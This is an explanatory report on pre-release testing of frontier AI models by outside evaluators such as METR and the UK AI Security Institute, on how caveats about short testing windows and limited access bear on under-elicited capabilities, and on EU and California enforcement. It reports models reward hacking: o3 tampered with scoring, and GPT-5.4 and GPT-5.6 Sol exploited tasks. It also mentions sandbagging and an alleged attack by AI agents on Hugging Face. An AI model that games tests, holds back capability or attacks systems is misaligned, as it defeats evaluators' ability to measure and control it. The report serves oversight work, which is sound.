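# Evaluators' reports of limited time and access as evidence that an AI model's dangerous capabilities were under-elicited

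## How outside evaluators test frontier AI models before release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but for some releases they also bring in outside evaluators. These are private or government organisations that test the model or review the developer's claims about it.

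Test results help developers decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Large developers publish safety policies with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the policy, or in some places a law, requires those safeguards. If a test misses an ability, the developer may release the model with too little protection. Outside evaluators often warn of this risk by writing that they had only a few days, that they lacked some kind of access, or that the model could probably do more than they measured. A caveat is a published statement of this kind, which limits what can be concluded from an evaluator's results.

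Five organisations do much of the published work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit, tests how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own.
- Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.
- SecureBio, a US biosecurity non-profit, tests how much practical help models give with dangerous biology.
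- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, and tries to break models' safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is its American counterpart.

### From invitation to system card

Most outside evaluations are voluntary, though California and dozens of other governments want to make audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The evaluations have no settled standard and their details change from one release to the next, but they follow roughly the same course.

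Outside testing starts when a developer invites an evaluator, and the developer chooses whom to ask, when, and about which risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, says a company may want an evaluator to check its own tests, to test the model by different methods, or to supply expertise it lacks. The reason matters to anyone reading the results, because an evaluator invited to check a set of virology questions may never have been asked to find out how much the model could do.

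The developer and the evaluator then sign a contract. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), these contracts are custom-written, the public rarely sees their terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025, the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described how its staff design the experiments, settle the scoring and outline the report before they start working with the model. They cannot settle the final prompts, tool set-up or model settings in advance, because those need trial and error on the model itself, so a short deadline reduces the time for that part of the work.

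Next the developer opens access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the version it later releases. The evaluator seldom receives a copy. It sends requests through an API (a programming interface) to the developer's servers and gets the answers back. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort such access into levels:

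- With black-box access the evaluator sees outputs only, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on its own data.
- White-box access opens all the internals.

Safety training makes capabilities harder to measure at every level of access. When a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the evaluator learns little about whether the model could have answered it. The AI Security Institute therefore also wants a "helpful-only" version, without the training that produces refusals.

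The testing window, the period in which the evaluator can use the model, is often short. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But during a longer window the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may end up with careful results for a version that nobody will use.

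During the testing window, the evaluator may run several kinds of tests. Some are sets of questions, often graded by another AI model. In others, the evaluator gives the model a task, such as finding a hidden string of text on a target computer, and a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. Experts may also probe the model by hand. The slowest studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

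The AI Security Institute grouped capability testing into tiers by effort. Light automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard testing, in which staff tune the set-up to the model, takes one to two weeks, and the deepest tier takes several weeks. The institute warned that the light tier gives low confidence that the results reflect the most advanced capabilities possible. On those timings, an evaluator with less than a week can do little beyond the light tier.

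The evaluator then drafts its findings and sends them to the developer, ideally early enough to affect the release decision. The developer's staff can legitimately correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But the review also gives the developer, which has a stake in the findings, a chance to soften the text, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hear corrections but keep control of their conclusions.

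Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. It often summarizes the outside evaluators' findings, and some evaluators publish a longer account themselves. Because the developer publishes the system card, it can hardly claim later that it did not know about a caveat printed there.

### What a failed test run leaves open

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computation or further training. The same model can score very differently depending on how well evaluators do this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. GPT-5.5 did better when the software around it condensed earlier steps so that the relevant facts remained available to it. In a test by the UK institute,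 raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried.

Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. A model that breaks into the target network once has shown that it can break into that network. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of budget, lost track of its earlier work, met a broken tool or held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

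Part of the doubt is statistical. Suppose a model, in a given set-up, solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* = 0.05, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. It takes 59 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. At the same 5% success rate, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

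Repeating the test solves only this part of the problem. Fifty-nine failures put a limit on *p* for one scaffold, one budget and one style of prompt, and *p* may be much higher with a better set-up. Suppose *M*(*s*) is the ability an evaluator measures with set-up *s*, and *C* is the most the model could do under any set-up that a capable user could realistically build. Measurement error aside, *M*(*s*) cannot exceed *C*, so every test gives a lower bound on *C*. A developer that wants to release a model with lighter safeguards needs an upper bound that gives some reason to believe *C* is below the threshold *T*. A result of *M*(*s*) < *T* does not provide one.

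To conclude from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer must also argue that the test set-up came close to the best available, or that the model failed by so wide a margin that better elicitation would not have closed the gap. An evaluator's report of limited time or access therefore matters more when the score is just under the threshold. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a well-motivated actor could. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common reasoning flaw in safety arguments.

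Evaluations can also overstate a model's capabilities. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that the model completes half the time, at roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted those. A test result is a lower bound on capability only if the model completed the tasks as intended, and an evaluator's remark that its results are uncertain does not always mean that the true figure is higher.

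Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model's measured ability materially below what it could do with reasonable further effort. The definition is limited to reasonable effort because almost any test would find a little more ability with unlimited money and time. OpenAI similarly calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", because the score then does not measure the capability in question. If evaluators have gone as far as is feasible and performance is still improving, OpenAI asks them to call the result a lower-bound estimate. A developer that has published this standard will find it harder to argue that a low score from a limited test set-up settles what its own model can do.

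### Who could hold a caveat against a developer

If an evaluator writes in a system card that it had four days and could not train the model further, that caveat, taken alone, supports treating its result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It does not establish how much higher the real ability was. The developer's own staff, who had the model for longer and with full access, may already have measured what the evaluator missed, and the law may not have required the developer to do more. Anyone who wants to hold the caveat against the developer needs other evidence on all three points.

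As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have decided a case based on an evaluator's report of limited time or access. The authorities that could do so have only recently begun to act on frontier models.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties, received additional questions about those duties. The requests are several steps short of a finding.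 The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will probably rely on what outside evaluators have already written.

A state attorney general could raise the same question under consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit concerns an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safeguards around its testing. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI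 over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The introduction to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* deals with containment and monitoring and cites no evaluator's caveat. In it, Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them carelessly, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that testers measured too little. The suit is still relevant because a statute that covers misleading statements about how a company runs its tests might also cover misleading statements about their results.

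Private groups can also take such questions to court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same California statute. The complaint opens with autonomous cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, a watchdog group had earlier accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law, SB 53, with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

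## Collecting the published caveats and reading what each one says

Whether a caveat is evidence of under-elicitation depends on its exact wording and on the test behind it. An evaluator who had only a week may have measured nearly everything the model could do, or may have spent most of the week repairing broken tools. Anyone relying on a caveat therefore has to find the evaluator's own report, copy the sentence in full and work out what the evaluator is claiming about the model.

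### Finding the original reports

There appears to be no official register of these caveats, but two lists help to locate them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated index of its model evaluations since March 2023. Each evaluation is labelled "Partnership" or "No company involvement", so a reader can tell whether the developer could have restricted the testing. The index omits METR's summaries on Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, three Anthropic models from 2026, so a search also has to cover METR's blog.

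Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had with various models before release. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and Chen made spot checks and corrections. Chen asks readers who need verified information to go to the original sources. The timeline is useful for finding reports but is a poor sample of them, because it includes only tests with a published duration. For example, it leaves out the joint American and British report on OpenAI's o1, which contains some of the most explicit caveats any evaluator has published.

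For each release, a reader needs both the evaluator's report and the developer's system card, because the two can differ in important ways. For example, OpenAI (2025) summarised METR's April 2025 testing of o3 and o4-mini in the models' system card. METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and o4-mini's at an hour and a quarter. Both exceeded those of other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, speeding up a program for a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored successful cheating as zero. According to OpenAI, the work "spanned 15 days", and METR had earlier checkpoints of the models and a subset of OpenAI's internal results.

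METR's report had a caveat that OpenAI's summary left out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". METR expected that higher performance "is possible with more elicitation effort". The system card does state that METR had 15 days, but theempirically closest remark in OpenAI's summary is a general one, that "accounting for known elicitation gaps may be important".

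Press quotations can differ from the original text. TechCrunch's version of METR's sentence has the words "on benchmarks" in brackets, which usually means that an editor added them. A lawyer who copied the sentence from the news story could argue about a limit that METR did not write.

Besides the sentence itself, the record should include the exact version of the model, the first and last days of access, the days the evaluator actually worked, the kind of access it had, and the date of publication. METR's index dates its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 April 2025, more than five weeks after Anthropic released the model on 24 February. A sentence that first appeared in April cannot by itself show what Anthropic knew in February, so an enforcer would need an earlier draft or an email to show that.

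### Five kinds of statement

One report from December 2024 contains nearly every kind of caveat. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), American and British government institutes that have since been renamed, jointly tested o1 before its release. They had "a limited period of access" to a version with faults in how it called tools and formatted its output. They described their findings as "preliminary in nature" and warned that people using the model in practice "will likely discover additional techniques" for getting better results from it.

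Those sentences support different conclusions. Across the published reports, such statements fall into five kinds:

- Time was short.
- Access or information was missing. The evaluator may have lacked a version of the model, some of its internals, or facts that only the developer had.
- The evaluator expects higher performance with more effort.
- The evaluator could not set an upper bound on the model's ability.
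- The results are "preliminary".

Three quantities help show how each kind of caveat bears on under-elicitation. *M*(*s*) is the ability measured with set-up *s*, *R* is the ability that reasonable further effort would have brought out, and *C* is the most that a capable user could realistically get from the model. Apart from measurement error, *R* lies between *M*(*s*) and *C*. The test under-elicited the model if *R* is materially higher than *M*(*s*).

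#### Short time and missing access

Statements about time and access describe the conditions of the test. They give a reason why *R* might be well above *M*(*s*), but don't show whether it was. A week may be enough for a set of multiple-choice questions, while three weeks may be too little to build a good scaffold for a new kind of model.

A statement about limited time is more useful when the evaluator explains what the deadline cut short, as the two institutes did for o1. Their staff ran trial versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks, checked the results for faults, adjusted the prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they made more repairs and ran everything again. A deadline can lower a score by limiting the number of these rounds of repair. The institutes wrote that a longer evaluation, with more resources and more agent designs, could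 reach clearer conclusions.

Missing information may have nothing to do with elicitation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review for METR "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, without the level of access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. They were reviewing a written argument about risk, not measuring what a model could do, so there was no score that better elicitation could have raised. Their caveat is about how far they could check Anthropic's reasoning.

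Good access does not guarantee a good measurement either. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint and raw reasoning, but did not consider any of the model's time-horizon figures robust, because the model cheated so often.

#### Higher performance expected

METR wrote that it expected higher performance from o3 with more elicitation effort. That amounts to asserting that *R* was greater than *M*(*s*), which is very close to the definition of under-elicitation, and METR had built the set-up and run the tests itself. Of the five kinds of caveat, this one gives an enforcer the most evidence.

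METR did not estimate how much longer o3's time horizon would have been with a better scaffold, and an improvement from 90 to 100 minutes would probably not be material. The developer can also dispute what counts as reasonable effort, though that argument looks weak for o3 because METR named simple scaffolds as a limit, and trying a more elaborate one is ordinary work for an evaluator.

The strength of the wording also matters. METR "expected" more from o3, and the two institutes thought users would "likely" find ways to improve o1's performance. Elsewhere in the same report, the institutes were more guarded. They had spent much less on each task than hiring a human to do it would have cost, and wrote that their results "may understate" what the models could achieve, which leaves open the possibility that the results understated nothing.

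METR gave a similarly weak caveat in a June 2025 report on six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR said it had spent "roughly one workday" on eliciting each model's abilities, and thought it possible that other scaffolds would work much better. Anyone could use these models, and METR's index lists the evaluation as having no company involvement, so the limit was METR's own choice. A caveat about limited elicitation therefore does not by itself show that a developer restricted the evaluation.

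In that report, METR also checked whether its token limits had lowered scores. It had capped each run at 2 million or 8 million tokens, depending on the model, and its preliminary analysis suggested that a higher cap would not have helped five of the six models much. A check like this narrows a caveat considerably, so the record should include both together.

#### No upper bound

An evaluator who cannot set an upper bound on the model's capability *C* cannot confidently name a figure *U* such that *C* ≤ *U*. The developer then lacks the upper bound it needs to justify lighter safeguards, although the evaluator is not claiming that the model could do more than the test showed. The evaluator's statement is therefore directly relevant to under-elicitation, but mainly as an answer to the developer's defence.

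Evaluators have reached this position in two ways. One is by finding signs during testing that further elicitation would raise the scores, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

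METR ran out of hard tasks for Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set meant to give a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread complicated instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

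METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks". To set an upper bound by testing alone, it would have needed to develop more hard tasks. Anthropic could fairly reply that the problem was a shortage of such tasks, and that METR did not blame poor prompts or weak scaffolds. The model's real ability may well have been higher than METR measured, but better elicitation on the same 38 tasks might not have revealed much more.

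Besides the test results, METR considered earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects that last several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. An enforcer who quoted only the sentence about the upper bound would misrepresent METR's view, as would a developer who quoted only the conclusion.

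Tests of Mythos Preview a few months earlier had reached a similar ceiling. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends well below 16 hours, so "at least" doesn't rule out a lower true figure.

#### "Preliminary"

Readers can infer almost nothing about under-elicitation from the word "preliminary", because evaluators use it for such different tests. METR called its evaluation of o1-preview preliminary after six days with the model. It used the same word for its evaluations of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it could have kept testing for months. In September, METR (2026) used it again for Claude Opus 5.5, after ten business days of access.

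Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The relevant ratio here is

P("preliminary" | the test under-elicited the model) / P("preliminary" | it did not).

If evaluators attach the word to hurried and unhurried tests alike, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the word is very weak evidence of under-elicitation. For o1, the two institutes said they meant a partial assessment, made at one point in time with methods that were still changing. Almost every test of a frontier model fits that description.

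#### Limits of other kinds

Some published limits fall outside these five kinds. In its summary on Opus 5.5, METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". This statement about scope matters if a developer cites METR as having confirmed that a model is below a threshold, but it is not evidence that METR measured too little.

Other caveats suggest that a score is too high. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, the model did particularly well on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's training had favoured tasks like this one. Collecting only the caveats that suggest hidden ability would misrepresent the evaluator's uncertainty.

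### The record from 2024 to 2026

The table below covers the main published examples, including METR's latest Mythos summary (METR, 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5.2. Where a row names miclchen, the window comes from the timeline's quotations of the original documents. The quoted words do too, unless the row names another source for them. A lawyer should read those originals before relying on the row. A dash means that the cited source does not give the detail.

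| Model | Evaluator | Testing window | Access | Words used | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 3–9 September, per miclchen | Pre-release model | "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" | No upper bound |
| o1 (2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Early version with tool faults | "will likely discover additional techniques" | Higher performance expected; short time; preliminary |
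| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR, per miclchen | 7 days of access | Earlier checkpoint | "given access to that checkpoint for 7 days" | Duration only |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | METR, per miclchen | About a week of work | – | "conducted in a single week" | Short time |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR, per TechCrunch | "15 days" per OpenAI; "only three weeks" per METR, quoted by miclchen | Earlier checkpoints; some internal results | "possible with more elicitation effort" | Higher performance expected; short time |
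| GPT-5 (2025) | METR, per miclchen | Three weeks of work | First checkpoint four weeks before release | "took place over three weeks" | Duration only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute, per miclchen | Less than a week | Early snapshot | "fairly short notice" (Anthropic's words) | Short time |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | METR, per The Decoder | Limited window in March | Early version | "at least 16 hours" | Short time; lower bound |
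| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio, per miclchen | 2–9 April | Two pre-release checkpoints | "from April 2nd to 9th" | Duration only |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | METR | – | API; a little information from Anthropic | "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" | No upper bound; short time; missing information; preliminary |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning; benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview | "preliminary assessment" | Preliminary |
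| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | API | "preliminary evaluation" | Preliminary |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | METR | Observations dated 23 September | API; some information from Anthropic; early snapshot | "some information provided by Anthropic" | Missing information |

Three of the rows contain only a duration, such as "METR had the checkpoint for 7 days." A duration becomes a caveat only if somebody connects it to the results. An enforcer can use an expert witness to make that connection, but should not attribute it to the evaluator.

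Of the tests with a stated length, METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5 were the longest, at about three weeks each. That is shorter than the 20 business days given in the EU's Code of Practice.

METR also relied less on its own tests for Mythos 5.1 than for o3. Its main result for o3 was a time horizon it had measured itself. For Mythos 5.1 it relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It ran a few tests of its own as a supplement. METR also used a source it could not disclose, and explained in a footnote that Anthropic printed in the system card that this source gave it more confidence in its sense of the model's upper bound.

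When a report relies on information from the developer, the length of the testing window matters less. An error in the information Anthropic supplied would probably have affected METR's view of Mythos 5.1 more than a third week with the API would have. The first question for anyone challenging METR's conclusion is therefore how METR checked that information.

### Common misreadings

#### Calendar days and working days

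Evaluators rarely specify whether the durations they publish are in calendar days or business days. METR had o1-preview from Tuesday 3 September to Monday 9 September 2024, which is six days by subtraction but includes only five weekdays. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, so comparing that figure to METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 understates the difference in working time.

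For o3, OpenAI reports 15 days and METR reports three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, but conflict if it counted calendar days, which would include only ten or eleven working days. Both figures should be recorded in their original words and converted only when the start and end dates are known. Some sources specify the unit. For example, miclchen lists three working days for the UK institute's test of Claude Opus 4.6.

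#### Access and testing

An evaluator may have access to a model for longer than it spends testing it. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Counting from first access to the day before release gives 20 business days, the figure a developer would prefer, but it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until the release. METR described its evaluation as taking three weeks, or about 15 business days, which is the figure a critic would prefer.

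The US institute had "a one-week window" for Claude Opus 4.5. At least two to three days of that week went to red-teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. The timeline does not show how the institute divided the rest. Evaluators also do not spend all of their working time on a model measuring it. The institutes' staff spent part of their time with o1 repairing their own software, reading transcripts and writing up the results.

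#### Early checkpoints and released models

Testing a checkpoint instead of the released model can raise or lower the score, and in the o1 report it may have done both. The version the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, so it may have refused fewer requests than the public model. It also had the tool-calling faults, and the institutes wrote that a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests. In the UK institute's cyber tests, o1 solved 79% of the tasks rated for a "technical non-expert" within ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 90%. The faults may explain part of that gap, or o1 may have been weaker at those tasks.

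It is also sometimes hard to tell which version of a model an evaluator had. In the disclaimer to the o1 report, the institutes refer to a pre-deployment version, but in the methods section they describe the tested version as "released on Dec 5, 2024". OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but in its paragraph on METR it mentions only earlier checkpoints. Someone who read only the general statement could conclude that METR had tested the final model.

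METR published its Mythos 5.2 summary on 9 November 2026, but the observations in it date from 23 September, almost seven weeks earlier, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR refers readers to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information, so the November summary is not METR's latest view of Anthropic's models.

#### Silence and adequate time

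Some reports omit how long the evaluator had. The evaluator may have had enough time, the contract may have kept the dates confidential, or nobody may have thought to include them. METR's summary on Mythos 5 gives no testing window, but it ends by listing more time among the things a better assessment would require. A reader who took the missing number as a sign of adequate time would be wrong.

The absence of caveats from a developer's summary is even weaker evidence. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it believes the model is far from replacing its research staff and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The summary does not mention that METR called its evaluation preliminary, or that METR was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold. Anthropic's sentence may be accurate, since an evaluation's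 findings can be consistent with a conclusion that the evaluation did not test very hard. Readers have to consult METR's own text to learn how hard METR tested this one.

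## Deciding which legal duty a caveat could help to prove

Once an enforcer has the exact words of a caveat, the next job is to find a legal duty that the developer may have broken. An evaluator does nothing unlawful by running out of time, so the caveat matters only as evidence of something the developer did or failed to do. It could support four charges:

- Access: the developer gave outside evaluators too little time, access or information.
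- Elicitation: the developer did too little to bring out the model's abilities, so its test scores were too low.
- Disclosure: the developer described its testing in a misleading way.
- Framework: the developer broke its own published safety framework.

An enforcer can prove the access charge without showing that the model had any hidden capability. If an evaluator needed four weeks and got one, the developer gave too little access, even if three more weeks of testing would not have changed the results. The elicitation charge does require proof of hidden capability, because it alleges that *R*, the ability that reasonable further effort would have brought out, was materially higher than anyone measured. For the disclosure and framework charges, the enforcer compares what the developer published with what it did.

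Only the EU's rules address how a developer should test a model and for how long. California's SB 53 mainly regulates what developers publish and whether they follow it, so it provides little basis for charging that a developer gave evaluators too little access or under-elicited a model's capabilities.

### Too little time or access

#### Where the 20 days come from

Article 55 of the AI Act is the binding EU rule for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not mention outside evaluators or the length of a test.

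Both come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers may use to show they comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the relevant text. Under Appendix 3.5, a company that has signed the Code commits to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff, and to giving those evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Under Appendix 3.4, adequate time means enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The appendix gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

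Because of the words "for example" and "most", twenty business days is a strong indication of the time expected under the Code but not a fixed minimum, and a developer can argue that a particular test needed less. Under the appendix, the right length depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. There is a good case for a shorter window when evaluators are rerunning an established set of virology questions on a new model, but a poor one when they are building new agent tasks for a model that has solved all the old ones.

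The number of days alone therefore does not prove a breach, even when it is half the Code's figure, as METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 were. The two institutes' account of repairing faulty tests for o1 is more useful to an enforcer, because the Code specifically requires enough time for debugging. An evaluator who writes that the deadline ended debugging early comes close to describing a breach of that requirement.

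#### What counts as adequate access

Appendix 3.4 also lists access to the model's activations and gradients (internal values that show how it processes text and how training would change it), its raw output scores, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. According to the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires. But the appendix uses "including, as appropriate", which leaves much of that minimum to the developer's judgement. Under the Code, signatories are also to consider the security risks of deeper access, so a developer that refused to share a model's internals could cite the risk of theft.

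Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify what access is appropriate in practice, and they propose a scale. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while a release with a significant jump in capability would need grey-box access and a step-change would need white-box access. If the AI Office adopted something like this scale, the caveat "we had API access only" would be much stronger evidence against a developer if it concerned the developer's most capable new model than if it concerned a small revision. However, the scale is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and the AI Office has no obligation to adopt it.

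The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each systemic risk separately. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ample time for METR, which tests autonomy, would not make up for a rushed biology evaluation. But if METR had ten days and another qualified evaluator had 25 days to study the same risk, the developer can say that the longer evaluation met its commitment.

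#### The two exceptions

Signatories can do without outside evaluators in two situations.

One exception applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment, or that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out. The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A caveat can undermine this exception if it reports that light-weight benchmarks missed much of what the new model can do, because equal scores are then poor evidence that the two models are equally safe. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover such measurement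 errors.

The other exception applies when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early and could not appoint one. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days, which is easy to confuse with the testing window. A developer relying on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception covers only the failure to appoint anyone, so it doesn't excuse giving an available evaluator just three days. A published caveat usually proves that at least one evaluator was available.

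#### From a short window to a fine

Even a clear departure from the Code does not lead straight to a fine. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the AI Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. For an access charge against a signatory, the Commission would probably have to establish that:

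1. the evaluator's time or access was inadequate for that risk and method;
2. the developer therefore cannot rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance for that evaluation;
3. the developer's other work, including its own testing, did not meet Article 55 by another route;
4. the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The caveat is direct evidence that the evaluator had too little time or access. It also helps to prove negligence if the evaluator complained before the release, because the developer then knew of the problem and released the model anyway. It does not help to show that the developer's other work fell short, so a developer with strong internal tests could concede that it gave METR too little time and still argue that it complied with Article 55.

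According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that has not signed has made no commitment on testing windows, but Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission would probably judge those means against the Code, and a caveat would then be evidence that they were inadequate.

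When enforcement starts also depends on a model's release date. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that enforcement began in August 2026 for newer models but starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025. The most explicit published caveats are about o1 and o3, which were released before that cutoff, while GPT-5 came out five days after it.

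### Inadequate elicitation

Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, signatories undertake to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". The appendix's examples include adjusting rate limits, scaffolding, tools and the computation a model can use while answering, as well as training the model further and improving its prompts. The appendix also sets two minimum standards that signatories must meet.

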